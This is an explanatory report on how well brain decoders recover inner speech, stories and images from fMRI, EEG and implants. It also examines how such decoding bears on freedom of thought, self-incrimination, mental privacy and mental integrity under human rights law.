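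In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a particular kind and colour in a grid of 100. The decoder could output only number words, and its language model did not use the preceding word, so it had no built-in tendency to count upwards. The decoded numbers rose during each trial, as expected if the participants were counting silently. With the full language model, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with almost none when the participants silently said ordinary sentences. Each grid contained 10 to 20 target shapes, so if the participants counted them one by one, the decoder missed most of the numbers.

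In the closest test to free thought, participants received only a topic, such as a favourite film quotation, or an instruction to clear their minds. The decoder produced more words when they thought about something verbal than when they tried to think of nothing. But the text was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase, and Kunz and colleagues state that they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. They did not publish the text because they couldn't tell whether it reflected the participants' thoughts and wanted to protect their privacy.

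Better electrodes might improve on this, but part of the obstacle may be the thoughts themselves. Counting and reciting lyrics involve definite words in a definite order, while much other thinking may never form sentences. Deliberate inner speech may also produce a stronger signal than everyday inner speech. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, used fMRI to scan eight people as they silently repeated syllables either softly or loudly, and found more activity in these areas when the inner speech was louder. Kunz and colleagues' participants, who concentrated on saying sentences clearly in their heads, may therefore have given the decoder an unusually good signal.

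Individual differences add to the uncertainty. Nature's *Brain-reading device is best yet at decoding ‘internal speech’* (2024) describes a study that decoded silently spoken words from the supramarginal gyrus, a region further back in the brain. One participant had fewer neurons that responded to one particular word, and researcher Christian Herff suggested that people may process internal speech differently.

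Spontaneous mental images have been studied even less than spontaneous words. Earlier research by Horikawa and others predicted which kinds of object people had dreamt of, so brain scans contain some information about uncued imagery. But that research classified what people saw rather than describing it, and Horikawa has not yet tried mind captioning on dreams or mind-wandering. He suggests comparing the decoder's output with people's own reports, so its score would depend on how well they remember and describe a passing thought.

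## Can someone be decoded without their cooperation?

The people in these experiments volunteered, so the results can't show directly what would happen to someone who refused. They do show how much a decoder depends on cooperation. The person has to supply recordings to train the decoder, lie still in the scanner or wear the device, pay attention to the material, and not try to spoil the result. The need for training recordings has shrunk fastest. The fMRI story decoder now needs about an hour of recordings from a new person instead of 16, and one image decoder gets crude results without any from that person.

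### Borrowing another person's decoder

Tang and colleagues tested their story decoder, published in 2023, on people whose scans it had not been trained on. The output was unintelligible, according to UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), and NIH concluded that a decoder could work only for the person it had been trained on. An earlier conference abstract by Tang, LeBel and colleagues, *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, makes the weaker claim that decoders trained on other people did "substantially worse".

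In 2025 Tang and Huth published a way to adapt an existing decoder to a new person. The new person spends about an hour in the scanner watching silent films, such as Pixar shorts (Airhart, 2025, *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*). The aim is to help people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, who may not understand the stories used in the original training.

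A conference version of the work, by Tang and Huth (2024), *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, describes the method. The new person and a "reference" person watch the same films. Linear regression then learns to predict the activity of each voxel in the reference brain from the activity of many voxels in the new one:

r̂ⱼ(t) = Σᵢ cⱼᵢ gᵢ(t)

Here gᵢ(t) is the new person's activity in voxel i at scan t, r̂ⱼ(t) is the predicted activity in voxel j of the reference brain, and the weights cⱼᵢ make up the "converter". When the new person later listens to a story, the converter turns their scans into those the reference person would probably have produced, and the reference person's decoder turns these into text. The information about words comes from the ten hours of stories that each reference person has already heard, not from the converter.

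Silent films can be used to transfer a language decoder from one person to another because some brain areas respond to the content of a story whether a person sees it or hears it. Matching those areas across the two brains is enough for the transfer.

Tang and Huth tested three people. For each person, they used the other two as references and combined those two people's decoders. The scores below measure how similar the decoded text was in meaning to a new story.

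| How the decoder was fitted to the listener | Data from the listener | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the listener's own scans | 10 hours of stories | 15.3 |
| Aligned using stories | 70 minutes | 9.2 |
| Aligned using silent films | 70 minutes | 8.3 |

Alignment therefore lowered the score by 40% with stories and 46% with films. Live Science's *AI 'brain decoder' can read a person's thoughts* describes the journal version's loss of accuracy as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The output can still be recognisable. In one passage, the speaker says she is a waitress at an ice cream parlour and knows it isn't where she wants to be. The decoder aligned with films produced text whose narrator has a boring job and dislikes having to take orders.

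The borrowed decoder did better than one trained only on the new person, given the same amount of data from that person. It may also improve without further help from them. In *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models*, Tang and Huth (2026) transferred maps of how the brain represents meaning, using as little as 20 minutes of film. The maps became more accurate when the researchers added reference people or used more data from each one. The study tested encoding models, not decoded text, but the story decoder relies on an encoding model, so similar gains are likely.

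The new person still has to provide the alignment scans. But someone who agrees to watch cartoons in a scanner may not realise that the scans could help decode language. Tang and Huth warn about this and call for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy.

### Pictures from an unfamiliar brain

Image decoders can work with even less data from a new person. Brain-IT can adapt to someone new with 15 minutes of scans. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) describes a model that needs no retraining, only a small set of the person's responses to known pictures. *ZEBRA* (2025) and *The Pictorial Cortex* (January 2026) describe models that need no calibration data from the person.

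The difficulty is that scans differ more between people than between pictures. Before any correction, two scans of one person looking at different photographs resemble each other more than scans of two people looking at the same photograph. The software in *The Pictorial Cortex* tries to separate the picture's contribution from everything else:

1. A neural network learns to compress a map of brain activity into a short list of numbers. It trains on scans of more than 40,000 people resting in a scanner for UK Biobank, a British health study.
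2. A second network splits the compressed scan into a part that depends on the picture and a remainder. It trains on a collection of scans from 219 people, with a few held back for testing. When two people have seen the same picture, the network must be able to swap the picture parts of their scans and still rebuild both scans.
3. For a new person, the software makes a first estimate of the picture part. It then simulates how the scan might have looked in each of the people it knows, extracts the picture part again from every simulation, and averages the results. A diffusion model draws a picture from the average.

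On NSD, the dataset behind most image decoders, reconstructions for the person left out of training matched the image that person saw better than a wrong alternative did 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average over four datasets was 71.2%. MindEye2, which the researchers retrained for the same test, scored only 56.5%. These scores are low for a pairwise test. Brain-IT reaches 96.4% on one with 40 hours of a person's own data. Adding people to the training data helped most between 10 and 25 people, and the gains had largely levelled off by 150.

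The NSD result also comes from one person, who had otherwise cooperated fully. They viewed thousands of photographs in the same scanner and under the same procedure as others in the training data, and the researchers identified each scan's dataset for the software. The experiment shows that a decoder can recover something about the pictures a person sees without training on that person, but not that this would work on an unwilling person in an unfamiliar scanner.

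A small amount of brain data from a person can be hard to use well. *Duala* (2026) reports that MindEye2's performance at matching images to brain scans fell by 41% when researchers adjusted it to new people.

### Lying still, listening and resisting

Nobody can secretly scan a person with fMRI, and moving the head is enough to spoil a scan. Huth hopes to transfer the story decoder to functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a portable method that measures blood flow with light. He told UT Austin News that it picks up the same kind of signal as fMRI, at lower resolution. The transfer, which he predicted but had not demonstrated, would make it easier to record people in ordinary places.

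To test the effect of attention, Tang's team played participants a recording of two people telling different stories at once and asked them to follow a different speaker each time it was repeated. The decoder reconstructed the story they were following. Someone can therefore keep a story out of the decoded text by ignoring it, at least when there is another story to listen to.

The team also asked participants to resist the decoder. While a story played, they either named and imagined animals or silently told themselves a different story. NIH reports that in both cases the decoder could not reproduce the story they were hearing. According to Airhart, resistance also defeats the newer decoder that needs only an hour of scans.

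This is good evidence that a person can hide a story they are hearing. It is weaker evidence that they could hide a memory or an intention, because the team tested resistance only with heard stories. Resistance also takes effort, and the person has to know when the recording is happening. If they resist by silently telling another story, the same decoder can partly recover that one, though they at least choose which story to expose.

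Research on detecting memories with EEG suggests that resistance may work less well when the test only checks whether someone recognises something. In these tests, a person sees a series of items, one of which would be familiar only to someone involved in a crime. Recognising it produces a voltage change called the P300 about a third of a second later. *Evidence of memory from brain data* describes how people can still interfere with the test by wiggling a toe or silently saying their own name when irrelevant items appear, which makes those items seem significant too.

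Researchers responded with a new version of the test, in which the extra mental work slowed people's reactions and revealed that they were using the trick. People then learned to combine the trick with the required button press, which removed the delay. The P300 still identified more than 80% of the "guilty" participants trained in this method, compared with reported rates above 90% without it. The test detects only whether someone recognises an item, which takes far less information than reconstructing a story. But the results show that a countermeasure can fail against a test designed to resist it.

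Tang accepts that the protection may not last. "Of course, this could all change as technology gets better," he told Physics World. His team also warned that someone could deliberately misinterpret inaccurate output, according to The Decoder's article *AI system reconstructs words from brain data*. For example, an interrogator who wants a confession might use the decoded text even if it is wrong.

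### Analysing stored recordings later

A person can try to resist decoding during a scan by thinking about animals, but can't change the recording afterwards. Anyone who keeps the recording can try to decode it again with better software.

Researchers already routinely decode old recordings without any further help from the person recorded. Willett and colleagues decoded more of T12's attempted speech correctly by running the same recordings through a better language model. *The Pictorial Cortex* relies entirely on scans that other teams had collected. In both cases, though, the experimenters already knew what the software was recovering, because they had asked T12 to say the sentences or had shown the photographs and films.

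Alignment could make old scans more revealing, because the two people being aligned have to watch the same film but not at the same time. If a volunteer once watched films in a scanner, researchers could later show those films to their own reference participants and use both sets of scans to build a converter, without the volunteer doing anything more. One collection used in *The Pictorial Cortex* contains scans of 177 people who each watched about an hour of film, close to the 70 minutes that Tang and Huth needed.

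Tang and Huth did not try this on stored scans from strangers, and the volunteer's other scans would also have to contain something private. The UK Biobank scans might, because people's minds wander while they rest. But the researchers used those scans only to teach the software how to compress brain activity. Nobody recorded what the 40,000 people were thinking, so nobody could check a decoded version. Researchers are already extracting more of what people saw, heard or tried to say, but the extraction of private thoughts from old scans remains a fear.

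### Leaks from an implant in daily use

People with speech implants have already supplied the data that trains their decoders, and they wear the device for much of the day. Their remaining protection is that trying to speak and thinking in words produce different brain activity.

That difference is real but incomplete, since a decoder trained only on attempted speech can partly recover sentences that people say silently when asked to. Kunz and colleagues came closer to private thought when they tested T12's memory for sequences of arrows. Classifiers trained on her attempts to say the direction words did better than chance on her brain activity while she silently remembered a sequence. However, she had been told to use words, and there were only a few directions to choose from.

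No experiment has shown an implant producing a readable transcript of private thoughts during ordinary use. T15's system rarely produces unintended words, and designers can train a decoder to ignore inner speech or keep it locked until the user silently says a password.

Future implants could reveal more private thought, depending on where they record. Sankaran and Chiong (2026) point out in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that motor cortex is usually only weakly active unless a person is trying to speak. The brain networks that represent meaning are also active when someone watches a film, listens to another person or thinks privately. But some strokes and some forms of ALS damage the speech motor cortex. Patients with that damage will probably need decoders that use earlier stages of language processing, where it is harder to tell whether a person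 means to communicate. Sankaran and Chiong therefore oppose a blanket ban on decoding meaning and want researchers to test whether decoders trained on intended speech also work on private thought.

An implant's recordings may also reveal things other than words. Ienca (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* that they could be used to track the progress of a disease, the response to medication or cognitive decline without decoding any sentences, but he doesn't report a test of this.

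### What a consumer headset can reveal

Companies sell EEG headsets that need no surgery, scanner or researcher. Sankaran and Chiong write that commercial devices give a rough indication of how tired or focused the user is. Ienca lists monitoring workers' alertness as one of the uses of brain data. Neither article reports how accurate the devices are.

Decoding sentences from such a headset remains hypothetical. Even with laboratory equipment and willing volunteers, many EEG-to-text systems do no better on brain recordings than on noise. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* found words harder to decode from EEG than from MEG. A headset with fewer sensors, worn by someone moving around, would probably do worse.

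Recognition tests based on the P300 are a more realistic concern because they need much less information. An app controls what its user sees, so it could show a series of faces or bank logos and check the recording for a response to the familiar one. The detection rates above come from controlled tests designed for the purpose, and they don't show how well this would work with a cheap headset at home.

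Measuring tiredness or focus requires less cooperation than decoding a story. The user doesn't have to attend to any particular material, and silently naming animals may not hide drowsiness. Ienca adds that software could estimate someone's risk of depression from general features of their EEG without decoding their thoughts. The surest way to refuse is to take the headset off, which may be difficult for someone whose employer requires it.

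## Does decoding thoughts violate the right to freedom of thought?

International law lets governments restrict speech, worship and privacy for a good enough reason, but it never lets them interfere with freedom of thought. If forced decoding breaches that right, a judge could not authorise it, even to solve a murder. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, because the treaties don't define "thought" and courts have rarely had to. The case for a breach is strongest when a decoder recovers what an unwilling person imagines or says silently. It is much weaker for the stories people hear and the pictures they look at, which are what most scanner-based decoders recover.

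### What the treaties protect

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) begins, "Everyone has the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, both binding treaties, use almost the same words. Both treaties let states limit how people manifest a religion or belief, for example to protect public safety, but neither allows limits on what people think. Lawyers call the protected inner sphere of thought the *forum internum*, and the outer sphere of speech and action the *forum externum*. Article 4 of the Covenant bars states from suspending freedom of thought, even in a public emergency.

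The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant, said in 1993 that Article 18 permits no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought. It added that "no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts", which is the best legal support for a ban on forced decoding. However, the Committee based this rule on Article 18(2), which bans coercion over religion or belief, and on Article 17, which protects privacy only against arbitrary or unlawful interference. A government could argue that the rule is part of the right to privacy and therefore has exceptions.

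The drafters left few clues about what they meant by "thought". According to *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, Nasseri's account of a lecture by the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, the Lebanese philosopher and diplomat Charles Malik pressed to include it because he worried about how much power modern states had over people's minds. Other delegates had persecuted scientists and dissidents in mind. In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century*, the barrister Susie Alegre (2017) says the right was later neglected partly because people assumed nobody could reach inner thoughts.

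Ahmed Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, made the first attempt within the United Nations to spell out what the right contains. Shaheed was then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert whose reports don't bind states. He proposed four attributes:

- Nobody may force a person to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish a person for their thoughts, including intentions they never carried out.
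- Nobody may impermissibly alter a person's thoughts, whether by coercion, manipulation or direct changes to the brain.
- States should create conditions in which people can think freely, for example through education and access to information.

Decoding mainly concerns the ban on forcing people to reveal their thoughts. The ban on punishment matters too if someone acts on the output.

### The argument against forced decoding

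The argument that forced decoding is always unlawful is short:

1. A state may never force a person to reveal a thought.
2. A decoder used on an unwilling person reveals that person's thoughts.
3. A state may therefore never force a person to undergo decoding.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The Committee's statement supports the rule against forcing people to reveal their thoughts, although courts routinely require witnesses to say what they remember. Whether decoders reveal thoughts depends partly on how well they work and partly on what "reveal" and "thought" mean.

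### Does a guess reveal a thought?

Shaheed writes that the predictive systems technology companies use to profile people don't, by their nature, reveal "actual" thoughts. One could say the same of a brain decoder, since its output is also a guess.

But uncertainty can't be what separates guessing from revealing. A confession made under threat is a standard example of forced disclosure, even though it is uncertain evidence, because people confess to things they haven't done. Jurors may become almost certain from a defendant's shopping receipts that he planned a poisoning, but nobody thinks that this violates his freedom of thought, because they have drawn a conclusion from what he did.

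Under a more workable definition, a state forces someone to reveal a thought when it takes information about an unexpressed thought from that person's brain against their will. This excludes ordinary inference from behaviour. It also makes the question partly measurable, because researchers can test how much the recording adds to what the examiner already knew. If the police have a list of five possible hiding places and a decoder raises the probability of the right one from 20% to 80%, it has revealed something important, even if the decoded text is mostly nonsense. But even fluent sentences from an EEG system reveal nothing about the person's thoughts if the system writes equally good ones when given noise instead of a brain recording.

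Decoders can also attribute thoughts to people who don't have them. Suppose a recognition test flags 90% of people who know a secret detail of a crime and 10% of people who don't, and that one suspect in ten knows it. Among 100 suspects, the test flags nine who know the detail and nine who don't. It hasn't revealed a thought of the second nine, but the police now suspect them of knowing the detail. In Shaheed's view, a state can violate the right by punishing people for their thoughts "regardless of whether those thoughts were accurately identified or not". On that view, a government couldn't defend itself by arguing that its decoder was inaccurate.

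Legal writers have sometimes relied on weak decoding results. Health Law Blog Sweden (2023) discusses Article 9 and cites Takagi and Nishimoto's picture decoder, whose published pictures were the best of several attempts. Shaheed mentions a study, retracted by its authors in 2023, that reported 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Shen (2013) had warned that too much talk of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would separate the legal debate from the science.

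In 2021 Shaheed reported that neurotechnology apparently couldn't decode thoughts that researchers had not defined in advance. Kunz and colleagues later detected uncued number words. This exception is small, but it involves the kind of content the right is supposed to protect.

### Which decoded content counts as thought?

The law professor Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, uses "thought" only for mental products with rich or substantive content, which excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. By that definition, a decoder that recovers an unspoken sentence reveals a thought, but a headset that measures tiredness doesn't. Other experts told Shaheed that emotions are an integral part of thinking.

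Lawyers mainly disagree about how important a thought must be for the right to protect it. Bublitz favours a broad definition that covers thoughts on any subject, as well as the activity of thinking. *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?* (Ligthart, 2025) defends a narrower definition, which primarily covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as political or philosophical convictions. It would generally exclude a preference for tea over coffee.

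Ligthart's best evidence is that the European Court of Human Rights repeatedly says Article 9 covers only views with "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". Bublitz objects that most of these judgments are about outward behaviour, such as religious practice, where a broad definition would exempt people from many general rules. An unexpressed thought rarely affects anyone else, so the law has less reason to define thought narrowly. Ligthart replies that Article 9 mentions outward manifestation only for religion and belief, so when the Court applies its standard to "thought" it must mean inner thought.

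That is a reasonable reading of the text, but the formula is weak evidence of what the Court would decide about a decoder. Ligthart accepts that the Court has never applied it in a case about inner thought. Older decisions are also mixed. The Court has treated an intention to vote for a particular party as a protected thought, which fits either definition. The former European Commission of Human Rights did the same for parents' wish to give their daughter a certain name, which is hard to fit into the narrow definition.

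Applied to what decoders recover, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Decoded content | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| A story the person is hearing or a picture they are looking at | Mostly no, because the content comes from outside | No |
| Attempted speech | Yes until the person expresses it, though a willing user has no complaint | Only if the content is weighty |
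| An imagined story or a silent sentence | Yes | Only if the content is weighty |
| Recognition of a face or a weapon | Arguable | Probably not |
| Tiredness or focus | Doubtful | No |

Decoding the stories a person hears can still reveal something private, such as what they pay attention to. Tang's decoder recovers whichever of two stories the listener attends to, so a government could use the same method to find out which of two political speeches a person was following.

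The narrow definition also has a practical weakness, because an examiner can't tell before the scan whether it will pick up a trivial thought or a political conviction. A rule that depends on a thought's content can therefore be applied only after the thought has been decoded, when it is too late to keep it secret. This is a good reason to judge forced decoding at least partly by its method.

### Can the right be absolute?

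The broader the definition of thought, the harder it is to defend a right without exceptions. The legal scholar Malcolm Evans warned in 1997 that a broad, absolute right might even prohibit advertising, because advertising changes what people think. In *Protecting Freedom of Thought in the Digital Age*, Alegre (2020) stresses that the right is absolute, unlike privacy or free expression, and she applies it to everyday technology. But if every inference about someone's mind counted as a violation, a doctor couldn't assess a silent patient's risk of suicide, and a court couldn't decide whether a killing was deliberate. Some scholars would also count diaries and search histories as thought. Shaheed notes that protecting these absolutely would cause difficulties for the justice system, and that privacy law already covers them.

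Witnesses are the hardest case for the rule against forced revelation, because a trial may depend on making someone disclose a memory. According to Nasseri, Bublitz answers that a duty to testify may require a person to remember something but doesn't interfere directly with their mind. This distinction has some force, because a reluctant witness can stay silent and accept the penalty, whereas a perfect decoder would reveal the answer anyway. But people can usually defeat present decoders, so for now the difference between testimony and decoding is smaller than Bublitz's argument suggests.

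Bublitz would keep the right absolute but apply it only to interferences that reach a certain level of seriousness. The importance of the thought and the intrusiveness of the method would both count. Ligthart thinks this could work and compares it with the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which is absolute but applies only to treatment above a minimum level of severity. That level depends on the method, its effects, the victim and the context. *Freedom of thought* (Ligthart and van de Pol, 2025) examines how such a threshold might apply to neurotechnology in criminal justice. The risk is that judges who want to allow a scan will find that it isn't serious enough to reach the threshold.

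Others would openly allow exceptions to the right. Simon McCarthy-Jones, who wrote *The Autonomous Mind*, can imagine a judge granting a warrant for a "mental search" after weighing the right against other interests. In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025), Ligthart denies that established law makes every part of the right absolute and proposes a few limitations that would leave its essence intact. Bublitz has also proposed exceptions, but only to restore the ability to think in people who can't decide for themselves, as in severe psychosis. These exceptions wouldn't allow memory detection to solve a crime.

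Philosophers have trouble justifying any absolute right. In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) point out that the usual moral arguments support only rights that can be overridden at least in extreme cases, such as to prevent a catastrophe. If a prisoner knew where a bomb was and a decoder could reveal the location, many people would want the police to use it. The ban on torture faces the same objection, but states have kept it absolute. The example also assumes that the decoder works on someone who is resisting. With current technology, the police would probably get an unreliable answer, so making an exception would give up the absolute right for little benefit.

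Calling the right absolute may matter less than either side thinks. Hengameh Saberi, responding to Bublitz's lecture, observed that even norms with the highest legal status are complicated for judges to apply alongside other basic principles.

### A court orders a suspect into a scanner

Suppose the police are investigating a stabbing and have kept the murder weapon, an unusual knife, out of the news. The suspect denies having seen it. A judge orders the suspect into an fMRI scanner to look at pictures of ten knives while software checks for signs of recognition. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* (Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) compares the three rights that could apply in Europe.

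The right to freedom of thought would prohibit the scan outright, but only if recognising a knife counts as a thought. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues consider this an open question. A court may order a witness to remember and report, so they ask why it may not order someone to look at a picture. One objection is that the scan forces the person to remember. Another is that it collects far more than the answer, and later analysis might extract other information from the recording, which isn't normally possible with a spoken statement.

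The right to private life, in Article 8 of the Convention, clearly covers the scan but allows exceptions. The scan would need a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and it would have to be necessary and proportionate. The European Court has repeatedly allowed the police to take DNA by force, even though a cell sample contains sensitive information about health and family. A narrow test might therefore be allowed too, and an EEG test that measures only the P300 would be easier to justify than an fMRI scan of the whole brain.

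The privilege against self-incrimination, which the Court derives from the right to a fair trial in Article 6, probably offers the suspect the best protection. It doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood or DNA, but the Court hasn't made clear what else falls into that category. On one interpretation, the privilege covers evidence that the police can't get without the suspect's cooperation. That would include the knife test, because the suspect has to look at the pictures, keep still and not use tricks to spoil the result, but not a scan of the brain's anatomy, which doctors could in theory perform under anaesthetic.

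| Right | Does it cover the knife test? | Can the state override it? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Unclear | No | Recognition may not count as thought |
| Private life | Yes | Yes, if the scan is lawful, necessary and proportionate | A serious crime may be reason enough |
| Privilege against self-incrimination | Probably | Generally not, to convict the suspect | Witnesses, parole decisions and tests that need no cooperation |

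If the privilege against self-incrimination depends on whether a test needs the suspect's cooperation, it will protect people less as decoders improve. A suspect can invoke it today because moving the head or thinking about something else ruins the test. A decoder that worked despite such resistance would produce evidence more like a blood sample, which can be taken without cooperation, and the suspect would lose the privilege when the technology was most dangerous.

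The privilege may already fail to protect stored recordings. If the suspect used a speech implant, the police could ask for a warrant to seize its saved data, and the privilege doesn't cover documents that the police obtain with a warrant. Freedom of thought would then matter much more, particularly if the data contained inner speech.

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects suspects from being forced to give "testimonial" evidence, but not physical evidence such as blood. Brain activity fits neither category well. *The Right to Silence Protects Mental Control* (2010) appeals to a common intuition that the police may not extract incriminating thoughts from a suspect's head. Farahany (2012), in *Incriminating Thoughts*, replaces the two categories with four: identifying features, automatic responses, stored material such as memories and papers, and responses uttered "silently or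 aloud". A suspect's reaction to a knife might count as an automatic response or a stored memory, while a silent answer to a detective's question would be an utterance.

American courts are already struggling with simpler versions of this problem. In CAFE's *The Thumb, the Thought, and the Fifth*, Farahany discusses two cases, *Payne* and *Brown*, about whether the police may make suspects unlock their phones with a thumb. The courts reached opposite results, though both considered how much mental effort the act involved. According to TalksOnLaw, the law professor Murphy considered whether thoughts detected by a brain scan would count as testimony and concluded that nobody really knows.

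At least one court has convicted someone partly on the basis of a brain test. Shaheed describes an Indian murder case in which the judge accepted the test as evidence that the defendant had lied about their memories, and imposed a life sentence. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* that investigators may not force such tests on anyone.

### Would people censor their own thoughts?

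Decoding could also restrict freedom of thought without revealing anything. If people believed that someone might read their thoughts, they might try to avoid the dangerous ones. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza argues that people can set their own rules of conduct only if they can keep their thoughts private, and that mind-reading therefore reduces their autonomy. Ligthart, Douglas and colleagues reply that finding out whether a suspect recognises a gun would hardly limit how that person lives. Their reply is convincing when the decoding is a single test with a narrow purpose, but not when an employer or a government records people's brains all day.

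The evidence for self-censorship comes from other kinds of surveillance. Shaheed cites research suggesting that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Chinese students in Australia and academics in 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa have reported censoring what they say or publish, for fear of what might happen to them or their relatives. Beyond these effects on expression, some scholars suggest that thorough surveillance also changes what people read and eventually what they think, which is plausible but harder to show.

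People may not be able to censor their thoughts the way they censor their speech. Some of the experts Shaheed cites say a person often can't stop a conscious thought once it has begun. Tang's experiments on resistance suggest that people have some control, at least for a while, but participants resisted the decoder by filling their minds with something they wouldn't otherwise have thought about. Someone who had to do this throughout the working day would lose some freedom of thought even if the decoder never produced a correct word.

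Self-censorship wouldn't require a working decoder either, since a worker who believed that a cheap EEG headset could read sentences might be just as careful about what they think. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers a headset, telling only some of them that it decodes their thoughts, and comparing what they choose to read and what they later report thinking about. They could also ask users of speech implants whether they avoid certain thoughts while the device is recording. For now, the fear that constant recording would make people censor their thoughts is reasonable, but no decoding experiment directly supports it.

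## Does reading a brain without changing it harm mental integrity?

A brain scan can expose a person's thoughts without altering their mind. On most definitions, such a scan doesn't harm mental integrity, which concerns unwanted interference with the mind. It may still breach mental privacy, a person's control over access to the contents of their mind. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, shows that either can be violated without the other. A hacker could damage a patient's brain by overstimulating it through an implant without learning anything about the patient, while someone who stole brain recordings from a server could learn a lot without affecting anyone's brain.

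The answer is less clear when the decoder's output appears to the person as a message on a screen or changes what an app shows them.

### What "mental integrity" means

Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000, gives everyone a right to "respect for his or her physical and mental integrity". It doesn't define the phrase, and its detailed rules concern medicine and biology, such as informed consent and a ban on reproductive cloning. In *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a report for the Council of Europe, Andorno (2025) notes that the background papers for Article 3 offer no guidance either. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't mention mental integrity. The European Court of Human Rights derives it mostly from the right to private life in Article 8, and requires an interference to have "sufficiently adverse" effects. According to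 Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, the Court has not explained what that threshold means.

Scholars have proposed several definitions. The narrowest comes from Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*. For them, an act threatens mental integrity only if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves direct access to a person's neural signals and manipulation of them.
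2. It happens without the person's informed consent.
3. It causes physical or psychological harm.

Under one proposal, hacking a brain implant to cause pain would count as harming mental integrity. Collecting or sharing brain recordings would fall under a separate right to mental privacy, which would also cover brain activity the person isn't aware of.

In 2014 Bublitz and another legal scholar, Reinhard Merkel, proposed a right to mental self-determination, based on the idea that people own their minds at least as much as their bodies. The right would forbid others from interfering severely with a person's mind "by undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses" (quoted in Ligthart). It also includes "freedom from mental manipulations" (quoted in Douglas and Forsberg 2021). Secretly making someone calmer could breach this right even if it did them good, but learning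 their secret would not in itself breach it, because they could still control what they think.

People can't choose which thoughts occur to them, or believe something just because they want to. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023) therefore take "control" to mean freedom from interference by other people.

Lavazza (2018) gives the widest definition of mental integrity in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*. Under this definition, without a person's consent, nobody may "read, spread, or alter" their mental states or brain data "in order to condition the individual in any way". Lavazza includes privacy in integrity because, in his view, mind-reading reduces a person's autonomy even when it does no direct harm. In *Philosophical foundation of the right to mental integrity*, Lavazza and Giorgi (2023) defend a single right that covers both privacy and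 integrity.

Cassinadri objects that someone who never learns of a breach won't start censoring their thoughts, and that a person may not care if others see, say, the anatomy of their brain. Andorno thinks the wide definition covers so much that it becomes useless. These are good reasons to keep mental integrity and mental privacy separate, but they don't refute Lavazza's point about autonomy, which supports protecting mental privacy just as strongly.

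### A scan, a display and a loop

Suppose a volunteer in a study of attention listens to two political speeches at once in an fMRI scanner. Someone later runs a decoder on the recording without her consent to find out which speech she was following, and she never learns of it. This breaches her mental privacy, but not her mental integrity as Ienca and Andorno define it, since nobody manipulated her neural signals, or as Bublitz and Merkel define it, since she kept control of her thoughts. Under Lavazza's definition, decoding the scan in order to send her tailored political messages would breach her mental integrity, but the phrase "in order to condition" seems to exclude decoding it merely out of curiosity.

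A forced scan is different because the person may be frightened and must look at or think about whatever the examiner chooses. The European Court has accepted that a well-founded fear of violence can interfere with mental integrity, so serious distress in the scanner might too. That harm would come from the coercion, and an identical scanner that recorded nothing would also cause it.

Another argument, weaker than it looks, compares a brain scan to a cheek swab. The Court regards even a painless swab, taken without consent, as an interference with bodily integrity, so a painless scan might likewise count as an interference with mental integrity. But a swab touches the body and removes something from it, whereas a scan doesn't have to change the mind. Their similarity is that both yield private information, which the right to private life already covers.

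Suppose an employer makes staff wear an EEG headset that shows each wearer, and nobody else, an estimate of how anxious they are. Seeing the display can change what people think, and a worker who reads forty times a day that she is anxious may well become so. Image decoding can also provide feedback, since it is now fast enough for researchers to show people reconstructions while they are still in the scanner. Feedback from a device can be very welcome, too. Cassinadri describes Rita Leggett, a woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of coming seizures in time to take medication.

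Even if the headset made her ill, it would not meet Ienca and Andorno's first condition, because it reads her brain directly but affects her only through her eyes. Bublitz and Merkel also distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and electrical stimulation, from indirect ones that pass through the senses. People can usually question what they see or hear, so on their view the display would count only if it undermined her control or exploited a weakness, such as an anxiety disorder. A message that appears to come from her own brain may be harder to dismiss than a manager's opinion, though that is a guess. Lavazza's definition would cover the headset if the employer used it to influence her.

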